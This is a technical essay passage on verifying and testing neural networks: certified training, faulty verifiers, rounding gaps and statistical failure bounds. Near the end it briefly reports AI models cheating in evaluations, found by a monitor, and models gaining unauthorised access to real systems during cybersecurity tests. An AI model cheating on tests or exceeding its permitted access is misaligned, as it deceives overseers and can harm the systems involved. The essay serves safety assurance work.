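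A stronger verifier can resolve some of the undecided images, which gives a minimum count of the false alarms a weaker one raised. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) lists published results for a CIFAR-10 network from 2024. At $\varepsilon = 2/255$, incomplete verification certified 51.35% of the test images, and exact verification certified 63.24%. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so the incomplete verifier raised at least 1,189 false alarms. For a network trained with the same method at $\varepsilon = 8/255$, the figures were 34.64% and 35.44%, a difference of only 80 images.

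Certified accuracy therefore depends on the verifier and its time limit as well as on the network. When Kaulen and colleagues compared many candidate networks, they ran the fastest bounding methods first and used slower ones only for images that were still unproved. They then used exact verification on a shortlist. In this sequence, a false alarm from a fast method only adds computing time. For one training method on CIFAR-10, the exact stage took 1,311 hours with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image and 208 hours with a limit of 100 seconds, and the same networks came out best under both limits.

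### Certified training and its cost

Ordinary training does nothing to keep a verifier's bounds tight, so most networks are hard to certify. Certified training addresses this by including the bounds in training.

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a loss, which measures how wrong the network's answers are. Ordinary training uses the loss on the original images. Adversarial training uses the loss on the most harmful altered image that an attack finds, which may underestimate the worst case. Certified training uses the loss on the worst output that the bounds allow, which overestimates the worst case. This loss falls as the network becomes easier to prove robust.

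The toy network illustrates the effect. Its output always satisfies $y > 0$, but interval bounds fail to prove this. If training reduced the weight on each ReLU from 1 to 0.7, the interval lower bound would rise to $1.5 - 0.7 - 0.7 = 0.1$, which is enough to prove the property. The output at $x = 1$ would also change, from 0.5 to 0.8. If 0.5 was the right answer, training would have made the network provable by making it less accurate.

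Interval bounds work best for training, although they are the loosest. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) attributes this to their relative smoothness and continuity. Training can adapt the network to loose bounds, which is not possible when verifying a finished network.

The best recent methods combine intervals with attacks. MTL-IBP, from 2024, uses a weighted average of the adversarial loss and the certified loss:

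$$\text{loss} = w \cdot \text{loss}_{\text{certified}} + (1-w) \cdot \text{loss}_{\text{adversarial}}$$

SABR, from 2023, computes interval bounds over a small box around the altered image the attack found, rather than over all permitted changes. This makes its training loss unsound, because the worst change might lie outside the box. The certificates are unaffected, since a sound verifier checks the finished network against all permitted changes.

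Certified training lowers accuracy on unaltered images. De Palma compared networks with the same architecture, some trained only against attacks and others trained for certification. On CIFAR-10 with $\varepsilon = 8/255$, the attack-trained network classified 78.16% of unaltered images correctly and the certified one 55.13%. With $\varepsilon = 2/255$, the gap was about 7 percentage points. On a version of the larger ImageNet dataset with reduced images, it was about 12 points, even though $\varepsilon$ was only 1/255.

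### Current results

Kaulen and colleagues compared four training methods, searching systematically for good settings with 300 trials per benchmark. The table compares their networks with the highest certified accuracy to results published in 2021 for training with interval bounds. Each cell gives ordinary accuracy, then certified accuracy.

| Dataset and maximum change | Published in 2021 | Highest certified accuracy listed in 2026 |
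|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits), 0.3 | 97.67% / 93.10% | 98.52% / 94.00% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 66.84% / 52.85% | 79.87% / 64.54% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 48.94% / 34.97% | 50.98% / 35.35% |
| Tiny ImageNet (200 classes), 1/255 | 25.92% / 17.87% | 39.75% / 30.67% |

Progress has been substantial for small changes but has stalled for larger ones. On CIFAR-10 with $\varepsilon = 8/255$, certified accuracy rose by less than half a percentage point in five years. The 2026 network in that row comes from interval training, the oldest of the four methods.

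Some of the apparent progress at small changes also came from better tuning. CROWN-IBP, a method from 2020, had a published ordinary accuracy of 67.60% and certified accuracy of 57.11% on CIFAR-10 with $\varepsilon = 2/255$. Kaulen and colleagues raised these to 76.33% and 60.94% by using better settings.

Kaulen and colleagues also show that accepting slightly lower certified accuracy can raise ordinary accuracy. On the same benchmark, one SABR network reached 81.96% ordinary accuracy and 64.11% certified accuracy. Its ordinary accuracy was about 2 points higher than that of the network in the table, and its certified accuracy was 0.4 points lower. Readers can't see this tradeoff when a paper reports only one network per method.

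These figures are somewhat optimistic. Kaulen and colleagues chose their settings by performance on the test images, which they describe as common practice and "clearly problematic". When they used separate images to choose the settings, the results on CIFAR-10 were almost always worse. Each proof still holds for its image, but tuning on the test set makes the percentage a poor estimate for new images. A safety case that quotes a certified accuracy should therefore state which images the developers used for tuning.

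De Palma's results include accuracy under attack, so they also show how many images remain undecided. The method, CC-Dist, trains a network for certification while also pushing its internal features towards those of an attack-trained network. The figures are averages over six training runs, with up to 600 seconds of exact verification per image:

| Dataset and maximum change | Ordinary | Under attack | Certified | Undecided |
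|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 81.59% | 70.62% | 64.43% | 6.19% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 55.18% | 36.40% | 35.05% | 1.35% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 43.86% | 32.30% | 27.61% | 4.69% |
| ImageNet at 64×64 pixels, 1/255 | 28.62% | 18.35% | 14.12% | 4.23% |

On CIFAR-10 with $\varepsilon = 8/255$, a perfect verifier could add at most 1.35 points to the certified accuracy of these networks. For almost 64% of the images, either the network misclassifies the original or an attack succeeds. Progress at this distance has therefore stalled mainly because the networks aren't robust, rather than because of false alarms. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations here, and notes that networks designed to limit how fast their output can change do better on this benchmark.

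Nearly all these results come from CNN7, a seven-layer network far smaller than commercial image models. Kaulen and colleagues call it the de facto standard for this research, and *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) uses it too.

### What ISO/IEC 24029-2 requires

The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2 (ISO/IEC, 2023) covers the use of formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. It distinguishes between demonstrating robustness, which statistical analysis can do, and proving it, which needs formal analysis. A formal method can return a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result. A third part of the series, on statistical methods, is still a draft.

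Most of the requirements concern the specification. The ISO/IEC standard uses "stability" to mean the extent to which a network's output stays the same when its inputs change. A stability criterion must define at least the range of inputs, the range of outputs and the property that should hold. It must apply to a whole domain of inputs, not just to a set of examples such as a validation dataset. The standard recommends such a criterion for any decision-making by a neural network, including classification.

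Developers can use certified accuracy to compare networks only if the networks perform the same task on the same domain and the certificates prove the same property. A certified accuracy of 64% at $\varepsilon = 2/255$ is not comparable with one of 35% at $\varepsilon = 8/255$, even on the same photographs, because the second figure allows for larger changes to each image, so the network with the lower figure might be more robust.

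The standard also warns that a local guarantee covers the surroundings of one test image and does not extend to other images. Certified accuracy is a count of local guarantees. Global guarantees cover all possible inputs and are easier to specify when each input has a meaning. ISO/IEC's example is aircraft collision avoidance, where engineers can state each input's valid range. No such list of ranges describes every photograph a classifier might receive.

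The requirements for a stability criterion include no minimum certified accuracy and no rule for inconclusive results. A regulator who relies on them must still decide what to do about a system that nobody has proved either safe or unsafe.

### Treating an unproved system as unsafe

One possible rule is to approve only systems with a proof and treat all others as unsafe. It seems fair to place the burden of proof on the developer, who chooses the design and can pay for a stronger verifier, while other people bear much of the harm if the system fails. Surviving an attack is also weaker evidence than it looks. Kaulen and colleagues warn that networks trained against one attack may be vulnerable to stronger ones.

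The rule has another advantage when developers optimise for it. Anything a sound verifier proves about a network is true, however hard they trained the network to satisfy the verifier, whereas a network trained to survive a known attack may resist only that attack.

The objection is that the rule selects for systems that are easy to analyse, which are not always the safest. De Palma's comparison of two networks with the same architecture, on CIFAR-10 with $\varepsilon = 2/255$, supports this objection:

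| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy (first 500 images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against attacks only | 88.23% | 73.26% | 1.2% |
| For certification (CC-Dist) | 81.55% | 70.71% | 64.4% |

The attack-trained network is more accurate than the certified network both on unaltered images and under attack, but the verifier could certify only 6 of its first 500 images. Its true robust accuracy could be anywhere from about 1% to 73%, while the certified network's is between about 64% and 71%. A regulator who required proofs would choose the certified network, which makes 668 more mistakes on 10,000 unaltered images.

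Which network is safer depends on how often harmful changes occur. Suppose that a fraction $p$ of the images in deployment carry the worst permitted change, that the rest are unaltered and that all mistakes are equally costly. If only certified images withstand the worst change, the two networks are equally accurate when

$$88.23\,(1-p) + 1.2\,p \;=\; 81.55\,(1-p) + 64.4\,p$$

which gives $p \approx 0.096$. Below about 10%, the attack-trained network makes fewer mistakes even if all of its undecided images are vulnerable. If instead every image that survived the attack is truly robust, the attack-trained network is better at any value of $p$.

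Accidental noise rarely produces the worst permitted change, so $p$ may be very small where nobody is trying to fool the system. An adversary who controls the inputs can push $p$ close to 1. The guaranteed accuracy would then be 64% for the certified network and 1% for the other. (Both calculations assume that small changes to pixels are the relevant hazard, which is a separate question.)

The rule is therefore reasonable where a safety case claims that a system withstands an adversary, because no one has established that claim for an unproved system. It is a poor way to choose between systems that mostly face ordinary inputs, because it can exclude the one that makes fewer mistakes. For such systems, a regulator needs to see accuracy on ordinary inputs, accuracy under attack and certified accuracy, along with an estimate of how often anyone will try to fool the system.

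## When a verifier certifies a property that is false

A rule that approves only systems with a proof is no safer than the proofs themselves. A sound verifier should never prove a false property, but "sound" can refer to three separate claims, and a safety case needs all of them:

- **Algorithm:** the mathematics never leads to "proved" for a false property.
- **Implementation:** the program follows the algorithm, with no bugs or rounding errors that change a verdict.
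- **Deployment:** the property is true of the network as the installed software and hardware compute it.

Papers about verifiers usually prove their claims for the algorithm, and even published proofs can contain mistakes. The 2017 proof that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete uses a few extra ReLUs to keep each input close to 0 or 1. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) point out that the published condition is true for every input between 0 and 1, so it excludes none of them. They supply a condition that works, so the theorem still holds. Most of the false proofs that researchers have found in actual verifiers come from the implementation or the deployment.

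### Planted counterexamples

Exposing a false proof requires a counterexample, but attacks often find none for the properties that are hardest to prove. In the 2023 verification competition, a tool called Marabou reported proofs for every property of the vision transformers, and no other tool had a counterexample to any of them. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) reports that these proofs were later found to be unsound because of problems with an external solver.

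So they built networks with planted counterexamples. They trained 26 small networks on random data to give a wrong answer, by a narrow margin, on each planted input and the right answer on the altered inputs that an attack found during training. Defending against each new attack tended to undo the defence against earlier ones, so they kept training on the attacks from the last 300 rounds.

Zhou and colleagues then ran stronger attacks, including one with 1,000 random starts of 5,000 steps each, and discarded every planted counterexample the attacks found, which left 206. In the two networks they measured, the average distance from a counterexample to an input with the right answer was less than 0.001, which helps explain why attacks miss them. They also included 260 ordinary instances so that developers could not assume every property was false.

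Three of the verifiers they tested certified some of the false properties:

| Verifier | False proofs, out of 206 | Networks affected |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 7 or 10, depending on how it splits cases | Two with average pooling |
| NeuralSAT | 4 or 10, depending on how it splits cases | The same two |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 | One with tanh units and two vision transformers |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 | None (does not support the transformers) |
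| PyRAT | 0 | None (does not support the transformers) |

The errors of α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both came from auto_LiRPA, the library they use to compute bounds. The bug was in its code for average-pooling layers, which shrink an image by replacing each small window of values with its average. The size of the window and the step by which it moves are separate settings, but the code was correct only if they were equal. Otherwise it returned wrong bounds without warning. The library's developers used the test cases to fix the bug. The cause of Marabou's errors is still unknown, though its developers suspect the way it interacts with the optimiser Gurobi.

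These bugs made the tools look better than their competitors. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT reported proofs for up to 75% of the ordinary instances for the average-pooling networks, while PyRAT and Marabou proved none. The 2023 version of Marabou reported proofs for all the ordinary instances for the vision transformers, while the other tools that could run proved none. A buyer who compared tools by the number of proofs would have chosen the faulty ones.

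A verifier can also pass this benchmark and still have serious bugs. Zhou and colleagues added a bug to α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT that discarded a random share of the new cases at each round of branch and bound. On the four networks in this experiment, neither tool produced a false proof until it was discarding at least 38% of the cases.

### Why agreement between tools can be weak evidence

A second verifier can expose the first one's errors, and the verification competition relies on this, since one tool's counterexample can refute another tool's proof. The average-pooling bug shows that this check can fail when the tools share code. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT search in different ways, and NeuralSAT borrows its search from logic solvers, but the same faulty library computed the bounds for both. On the network with nine planted counterexamples, both tools certified all nine false properties when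 they split on the states of individual units, so their agreement added almost nothing to the result from one tool.

PyRAT didn't prove or refute anything about the average-pooling networks, so it gave no false results for them. Comparing its answers with those of the other two tools would have revealed no contradiction.

Shared code can make two tools much more likely to prove the same false property, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose each tool wrongly proves 1% of false properties. If their errors are independent, both will prove the same false property about once in 10,000 cases. If half of each tool's errors come from a shared library, this happens about once in 200 cases, or 50 times as often.

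Verifiers often share components. SuperSimple, the basic tool in the 2026 competition, also uses auto_LiRPA. α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and Vibecheck can all call Gurobi, the optimiser that Marabou's developers suspect. Tools may also share the code that reads the specification. Ladner and colleagues explain that the competition's original specification format had no standard parser, so each team wrote its own, and the tools accepted slightly different syntax. The 2026 format comes with ready-made parsers, which makes it less likely that two tools will check different properties by accident, but a bug in a shared parser could cause every tool that uses it to misread the specification.

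A safety case that cites two verifiers should therefore list the libraries, solvers and parsers they have in common.

### Incorrect results in the 2026 competition

Eight of the 13 tools in the main track of the 2026 competition had at least one result that the organisers counted as incorrect:

| Tool | Incorrect results | Where they occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 661 on the text classifiers, 294 elsewhere |
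| NeuralSAT | 94 | 86 on the text classifiers, 8 on SoundnessBench |
| nnenum | 58 | 54 on the text classifiers, 4 elsewhere |
| SuperSimple | 14 | Networks built from logic puzzles |
| ACT | 10 | 7 on distorted images of digits, 3 on ACAS Xu |
| SobolBox | 2 | Image generators |
| CORA | 1 | Networks built from logic puzzles |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

Some of these incorrect results are violations reported without a valid counterexample, not false proofs. Agate is an early prototype, and its developer says a last-minute bug spoiled its counterexamples. That would explain why the organisers accepted none of them, and why Agate had 661 incorrect results on the text classifiers, where 662 properties are false. A spoiled counterexample is much less dangerous than a false proof because it is easy to detect.

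α,β-CROWN's one incorrect result came on a version of SoundnessBench that its own team had proposed for the competition.

The opposite problem occurs when a tool answers "proved" without having a proof. SobolBox samples a network's outputs, searches for the extreme values, and answers "proved" if none of them violates the property. Its developer describes these verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound". The competition still gave SobolBox credit for 204 of them, because no other tool had a counterexample and the scoring does not otherwise distinguish a proof from a good guess. On the image generators, SobolBox received credit for nine proofs, while no other tool had more than eight.

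The stricter 2026 rules for counterexamples removed one source of contradictory verdicts. A property that holds for every $x$ up to 1 may fail at 1.0001, but that input no longer counts as a counterexample. A counterexample whose output violates the property only within the organisers' small tolerance still earns full points, though it can't discredit another tool's proof.

The software that the organisers use to check counterexamples also rounds, so one ambiguity remains. Suppose that a property requires $y > 0$ and that the exact output for some input is 0.000001. If rounding turns this into −0.000001, the organisers count the input as a valid counterexample and mark a tool wrong for proving the property, even though its proof may be correct for the idealised network. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that any check of such borderline cases depends on the implementation.

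### What an AI-written verifier's clean record means

Vibecheck, the largely AI-written verifier that finished second, had no incorrect results, but this is weaker evidence than the number of its proofs suggests. The competition can expose a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. Going by the results for each benchmark, other tools found counterexamples to at least 22 properties for which Vibecheck found none, and Vibecheck did not claim a proof for any of them. Its record therefore depends on perhaps two dozen informative cases, and its proofs went largely untested.

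The same reasoning applies to tools written by people, and experienced researchers wrote both auto_LiRPA and Marabou. Who wrote a verifier is therefore a poor guide to whether its proofs are correct. AI authorship may matter more when someone uses two verifiers to check each other, because if the same model wrote both, they could contain the same mistake even without a shared library.

Deciding whether a tool is reliable enough for a particular use requires evidence about the tool itself. Aviation makes this decision through a process called tool qualification. For a verifier, useful evidence includes its results on properties known to be false. The competition's organisers plan to explore scoring tools against known answers where these exist, which would expose some false proofs that no other tool can refute.

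### Rounding and the deployed network

A verifier with no bugs can still certify a false property of the deployed network. Proofs usually concern an idealised network that computes with real numbers, whereas computers use floating-point numbers, which have limited precision. The standard 64-bit format can represent every whole number up to $2^{53}$, but above that only every second one. The result of a simple sum can therefore depend on the order of the operations:

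$$(2^{53} + 1) - 2^{53} = 0, \qquad (2^{53} - 2^{53}) + 1 = 1$$

In the first sum, $2^{53}+1$ has no exact representation, so the computer rounds it to $2^{53}$ and the 1 disappears. The second sum never needs rounding. In real arithmetic, both sums equal 1.

Each unit in a neural network adds up many numbers, and the order of addition can vary with the hardware, the software library and the number of inputs processed together. On parallel hardware, the order can even vary between runs.

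Careful verifiers allow for their own rounding by rounding each lower bound down and each upper bound up, so the computed range always contains the exact real-number result. Szász and colleagues prove that this doesn't guarantee soundness for the deployed network. In the sums above, a verifier that uses the second order computes a range containing only 1, but deployed software that uses the first order outputs 0. Szász and colleagues show that such cases exist for interval bounds whenever the deployed system might add in any order. More precise methods, such as linear bounds, have the same weakness because they do the same calculation on a plain sum.

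Running the verifier at higher precision doesn't help, because it makes the result more accurate for the idealised network but not for the deployed one. A verifier could instead search for the order of additions that gives the most extreme result. But simple rules such as adding the largest numbers first do not always find it, and Szász and colleagues suspect that finding it is NP-hard.

Researchers tested eight existing verifiers on four types of handwritten-digit classifiers, built to behave differently depending on how the computer does arithmetic. The same network could classify 98.11% of the test images correctly in one environment and 0.11% in another. In some cases, changing the number of images processed together was enough to cause this. All eight verifiers caught the easiest type, but each gave false certificates for at least two of the other three.

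These networks were sabotaged, so the results are weak evidence of how often an honestly trained network would fail this way. They matter most when a developer does not trust a network's supplier, because a valid proof about the idealised network does not rule out sabotage.

An ordinary function can also lose a property through rounding. Manino and colleagues give the example of SoftSign, which some networks use in place of ReLU:

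$$\text{SoftSign}(x) = \frac{x}{|x|+1}$$

In real arithmetic, this function never decreases as $x$ increases. In 32-bit arithmetic, an input of 15 gives 0.9375, but an input of about 15.000003 gives 0.93749994. A proof that the output never decreases would be correct for real arithmetic, but the program would still violate the property.

The difference here is tiny, so a property that holds by a wide margin is much less likely to fail because of rounding. Safety cases should therefore report the margin of each proof as well as the verdict. They should also specify the hardware, software version, numerical precision and batch size for which the claim is meant to hold.

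### Verifying the code itself

Cordeiro and colleagues call the difference between the idealised network and the deployed one the "implementation gap". One way to close it is to verify the program that runs the network, including its floating-point operations. General-purpose software verifiers can in principle do this for programs written in C.

Manino and colleagues tested eight of these verifiers on 912 small programs, of which 450 satisfy their specification and 462 violate it. The programs range from single mathematical functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters. For the simplest functions, they determined whether each property held by trying every 32-bit input. In floating-point arithmetic, 16 of 58 basic properties of functions such as sine and logarithm failed, as did 13 of 57 properties of activation functions such as ReLU.

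On average, the verifiers gave a correct verdict on 11% of the programs and an incorrect one on 3%, with no verdict on the rest. About one in five of their verdicts was therefore wrong. They could not reliably check more than one layer of a network at a time. Supplying explicit code for the mathematical functions made little difference.

For now, developers must choose between specialised tools that can analyse large networks in idealised form and general tools that analyse the actual program but often fail or give wrong answers. Most of the general tools did much better in 2024, after the release of an earlier version of the benchmark, but the gains since the latest version have been smaller.

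### Remedies and what each leaves trusted

**Machine-checkable proofs** reduce the need to trust the verifier. Along with its answer, the verifier outputs a proof that a separate, simpler program can check. For example, the toy network from the earlier sections computes $y = 1.5 - \text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(-x)$ for $x$ between −1 and 1, and a proof that $y > 0$ has two cases. When $x \ge 0$, the output is $1.5 - x$, so a violation would require $x \ge 1.5$. Combining this with the limit $x \le 1$ gives $1.5 \le 1$, which is impossible. The case $x \le 0$ works the same way.

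The verifier only has to record how it split the cases and which inequalities to combine in each. The checker does the additions and confirms that the cases cover every input. This works for any ReLU network because, by Farkas' lemma, if a set of linear inequalities has no solution, some weighted sum of them produces a contradiction like the one above.

If the checker is correct, a bug in the verifier's search can no longer cause a missed violation, because the checker rejects the faulty proof and the result is a false alarm. But the translation of the network and the property into inequalities must also be correct, and the proof still concerns the idealised network. Zhou and colleagues also note that existing proof-producing methods work only with particular verifiers.

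Verified checkers address the risk of bugs in the checker. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues used Imandra, a programming language with a theorem prover, to build one for Marabou's proofs. A checker is easier to prove correct than a whole verifier because the checker does not have to search. Users still have to trust the theorem prover and the translation of the network and the property.

Scale is a problem if the theorem prover has to handle the network itself. Daggitt (2026) warns that merely writing down a network can crash an interactive theorem prover. Daggitt also notes that PyTorch, a machine-learning library, has more than 3,500 types of operation. A theorem prover would need a precise definition of each one that a network uses.

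**Fixed-point arithmetic** addresses deployment by storing every number as a whole multiple of a fixed unit, such as 1/1024. Adding these numbers is exact unless the result is too large to store, so the order of addition no longer affects the sum. Multiplication still requires rounding, but the error has a known limit that a verifier can include in its bounds. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic as a possible way to get proofs that hold in deployment. Developers must still show that no result becomes too large, that the converted network remains accurate, and that the compiler and chip do the arithmetic correctly. Fixed-point arithmetic also does not protect against bugs in the verifier.

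**Verified certifier code** is the most ambitious remedy. Developers prove once that the verifier's program never returns "proved" for a false property, so users don't have to check each result. For auto_LiRPA, such a proof would have failed unless the developers fixed the pooling code or stated that the window's size and step must be equal. Users would still have to trust the proof checker, the compiler, and the formal statement of what "proved" means.

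AI may make formal verification much cheaper. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes an AI coding agent that wrote 77,700 lines of security software under human supervision, while a proof tool checked 49,280 conditions. The supervision cost 20 to 40 times less than verifying the code by hand. However, the proofs missed several critical defects. A proof covers only the properties someone has written down, so verified code still needs testing and review.

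## Sampling-based testing and what a clean record proves

Testing avoids some of the problems that undermine proofs. Engineers can test the installed software on its real hardware, so the results include the effects of rounding. A reviewer may also notice a fault that nobody thought to rule out in the specification. But tests cover only a sample of the possible inputs. A clean record, meaning a series of tests with no failures, supports an upper bound on how often the system is likely to fail, but it can't show that the system never will.

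### The zero-failure bound

Suppose that a system fails on a fraction $p$ of its uses, and that engineers pick $n$ uses at random and test it on those. Each test passes with probability $1-p$, so all $n$ pass with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% bound is the value of $p$ at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

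The approximation works for large $n$ because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Clean tests | 95% bound on the failure probability | Failures the bound permits in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 259 million |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3 million |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

The ten-input test in the first section missed a violation that covered one sixteenth of the inputs, or about 6%. Ten clean tests support an upper bound of 26% on the share of inputs with violations, so they did not rule this one out.

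The 95% describes the test method. If a system's true failure probability is above the bound, fewer than 5% of such test campaigns will come out clean. To say that this particular system is 95% likely to meet the bound, engineers also need a prior probability.

Test campaigns of this kind also reject many adequate systems. A system that fails once in a million uses has only a 5% chance of passing three million tests in a row. To have a 90% chance, a system must fail no more than about once in 28 million uses. Engineers can reject fewer adequate systems by planning a longer campaign that allows one failure. About 4.7 million tests with at most one failure support the same bound of one in a million.

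### What the bound assumes

The formula is valid only if the tests are independent, their inputs are drawn from the operating distribution (the frequencies with which inputs occur in deployment), the system stays unchanged and failures can be recognised reliably.

Repeated or similar tests break the independence assumption. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 language models 544 prompts that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The prompts form 136 families of four variants, and each model answered every prompt six times, for a total of 3,264 answers per model. If a model got all of them right, the formula with $n = 3{,}264$ would give a bound of 0.09%. But a model that answers a prompt correctly once will often do so again, so the six answers are not independent tests. Counting each prompt once gives a bound of 0.55%, and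 counting each family once gives 2.2%.

Even the wider bounds would not apply to ordinary use. The benchmark includes only prompts on which at least one model in a trial panel had failed, so it does not reflect how often such questions occur in deployment.

Realistic test inputs can come from the users of an earlier model. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe how OpenAI does this in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. OpenAI samples conversations with its current model, cuts each one off after a user's message, and has the new model write the next response. An automated grader then counts the bad responses. The sample leaves out business customers, API users and conversations with attached files, so the results apply only to the remaining traffic. That traffic also changes with world events, the seasons and new tools.

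The system must stay the same because a clean record applies only to the version tested. If developers retrain a model or change its standing instructions, they have to start counting again or argue that the change is harmless. They must also count the versions they rejected. Suppose a team tests 20 separately built candidates, each with a failure rate exactly at the bound, and will release one that has a clean record. Each candidate has a 5% chance of a clean record, so the chance that at least one has a clean record is 64%.

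Failures that the grader misses weaken the bound. If a grader recognises only half of all failures, $n$ clean tests support a bound of about $6/n$ rather than $3/n$. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, used an automated monitor to look for models cheating in its evaluations. AISI treats the measured cheating rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases.

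Failures can also be in records that nobody checked. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search had missed a set of relevant transcripts that contained a fourth incident. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found no others of similar severity.

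Williams and colleagues looked for new kinds of misbehaviour in about 700,000 responses. They allowed for imperfect recognition by assuming that they would notice a new kind only if it appeared at least ten times. They also allowed for up to ten new kinds, and accepted at most a 5% chance of missing any that occurred at or above their detection threshold. Under these assumptions, a misbehaviour at the threshold must appear about 20 times on average, whereas the zero-failure bound requires an average of only three. Their threshold was therefore 0.00286% of responses, compared with 0.00043% from the zero-failure bound. A misbehaviour at their threshold would occur about 28,600 times in a billion responses.

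### Single-try and consistent accuracy

Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so a model can pass a test once and fail it later. Kelly and colleagues therefore report two figures. Single-try accuracy is the share of all answers that are correct. Their stricter measure is the probability that a model answers correctly 16 times, four times on each of the four variants in a family.

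The five best models on the stricter measure had single-try accuracies of 96% to 98%, but they averaged only 85.8% when all 16 answers had to be right. The last column below shows what the stricter figure would be if every answer had the same independent chance of being wrong:

| Model | Single try | All 16 right | All 16 right, if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
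| GPT-6.1 Sol | 96.1% | 79.1% | 53% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 23% |

The real figures are higher than the last column because errors are concentrated on certain prompts. GPT-6.2 Astra had a 97.5% probability of answering a prompt correctly on all four tries, barely less than its single-try accuracy. Nearly all its errors were therefore on prompts it got wrong every time, and one try per prompt would have revealed them. Claude Opus 5.5 was less consistent, with a probability of 87.8%, so a single correct answer was weaker evidence that the next would also be correct.

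Single-try accuracy doesn't determine consistency. GPT-6.1 Sol did slightly better than Gemini 4 Carbon on a single try and slightly worse at getting all 16 tries right, although both differences are within the margin of error. The single-try figure is what matters to someone who asks one question, but an automated process that fails if any of its steps fails needs to be tested on the whole sequence.

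### Why testing cannot establish very low failure rates

Aviation's strictest numerical safety target is one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Engineers would need about three billion failure-free hours, or some 340,000 years, to support that target by testing alone. Running 10,000 copies at once would still take 34 years, and engineers would have to start again after any change to the software.

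Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA made this argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They also rejected two possible shortcuts.

Testers can try to save time by repairing each fault as it appears, plotting how the failure rate falls, and extrapolating the curve. But the faults that matter at very low failure rates appear so seldom that collecting enough data to fit the curve also takes far too long.

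The other is redundancy, in which two teams write separate programs for the same task and the system fails only if both fail in the same hour. As with verifiers that share code, overlapping errors undermine this. If each program fails once in 100,000 hours, independent failures coincide once in 10 billion hours, but if 1% of one program's failures coincide with the other's, the system fails once in 10 million. Butler and Finelli pointed to experiments in which separately written programs failed together more often than independence would predict. To show that two particular programs fail independently, engineers would have to measure how often they fail together, and that rate is too low to measure by testing.

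Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion by a Bayesian route in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). Suppose that engineers begin with no idea of the failure rate and treat all values as equally plausible. After $t$ hours without failure, the probability that the system survives another $s$ hours is

$$P(\text{no failure in the next } s \text{ hours}) = \frac{t}{t+s}$$

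A system that has run for $t$ hours without failure therefore has an even chance of running for another $t$. After 10,000 clean hours, a little over a year, the chance of surviving another billion hours is about 1 in 100,000.

### How far prior evidence can shorten testing

A Bayesian would reply that engineers rarely begin with no idea of the failure rate. They may know how the system works, which of its properties a verifier has proved, or how similar systems have performed. In the simplest version of Littlewood and Strigini's model, such evidence counts as $b$ extra failure-free hours, so $b + t$ replaces $t$ in the formula.

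The credit can be large, but someone has to justify it. To reach an even chance of surviving a million hours after 1,000 hours of testing, engineers must start with a credit of 999,000 hours. Nearly all their confidence then comes from the prior evidence rather than the testing.

Prior evidence is more useful when it supports the claim that a system has no faults at all, as a proof might. Suppose that engineers give this claim a probability $q$. To be cautious, they assume that if the system does have a fault, it fails just over once in a million uses, which is the hardest unacceptable rate to detect. After $n$ clean tests, the odds that the system is free of faults are

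$$\frac{q}{1-q} \times e^{\,n/1{,}000{,}000}$$

They need odds of 19 to 1 to be 95% confident that the failure probability is no more than one in a million:

| Prior probability of no faults | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2.9 million |
| 80% | 1.6 million |
| 90% | 750,000 |
| 95% | None |

Raising the prior from 50% to 90% cuts the required testing by about three quarters. For a bound of one in a billion per hour, the same engineers would still need 750 million clean hours, or about 85,000 years, unless their prior already met the target. The reply works at moderate failure rates. At very low ones, the safety case depends almost entirely on the prior evidence, and reviewers should examine that evidence at least as closely as the test results.

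AI developers already reason this way. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that it doesn't know about. A misaligned model has goals or behaviour that its developers did not intend. One of the report's four supporting claims is that experience with earlier models makes such misalignment unlikely. The report also lists a limitation, which is that a model's capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, making earlier models a poor guide to the next one.

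### Random sampling and directed search

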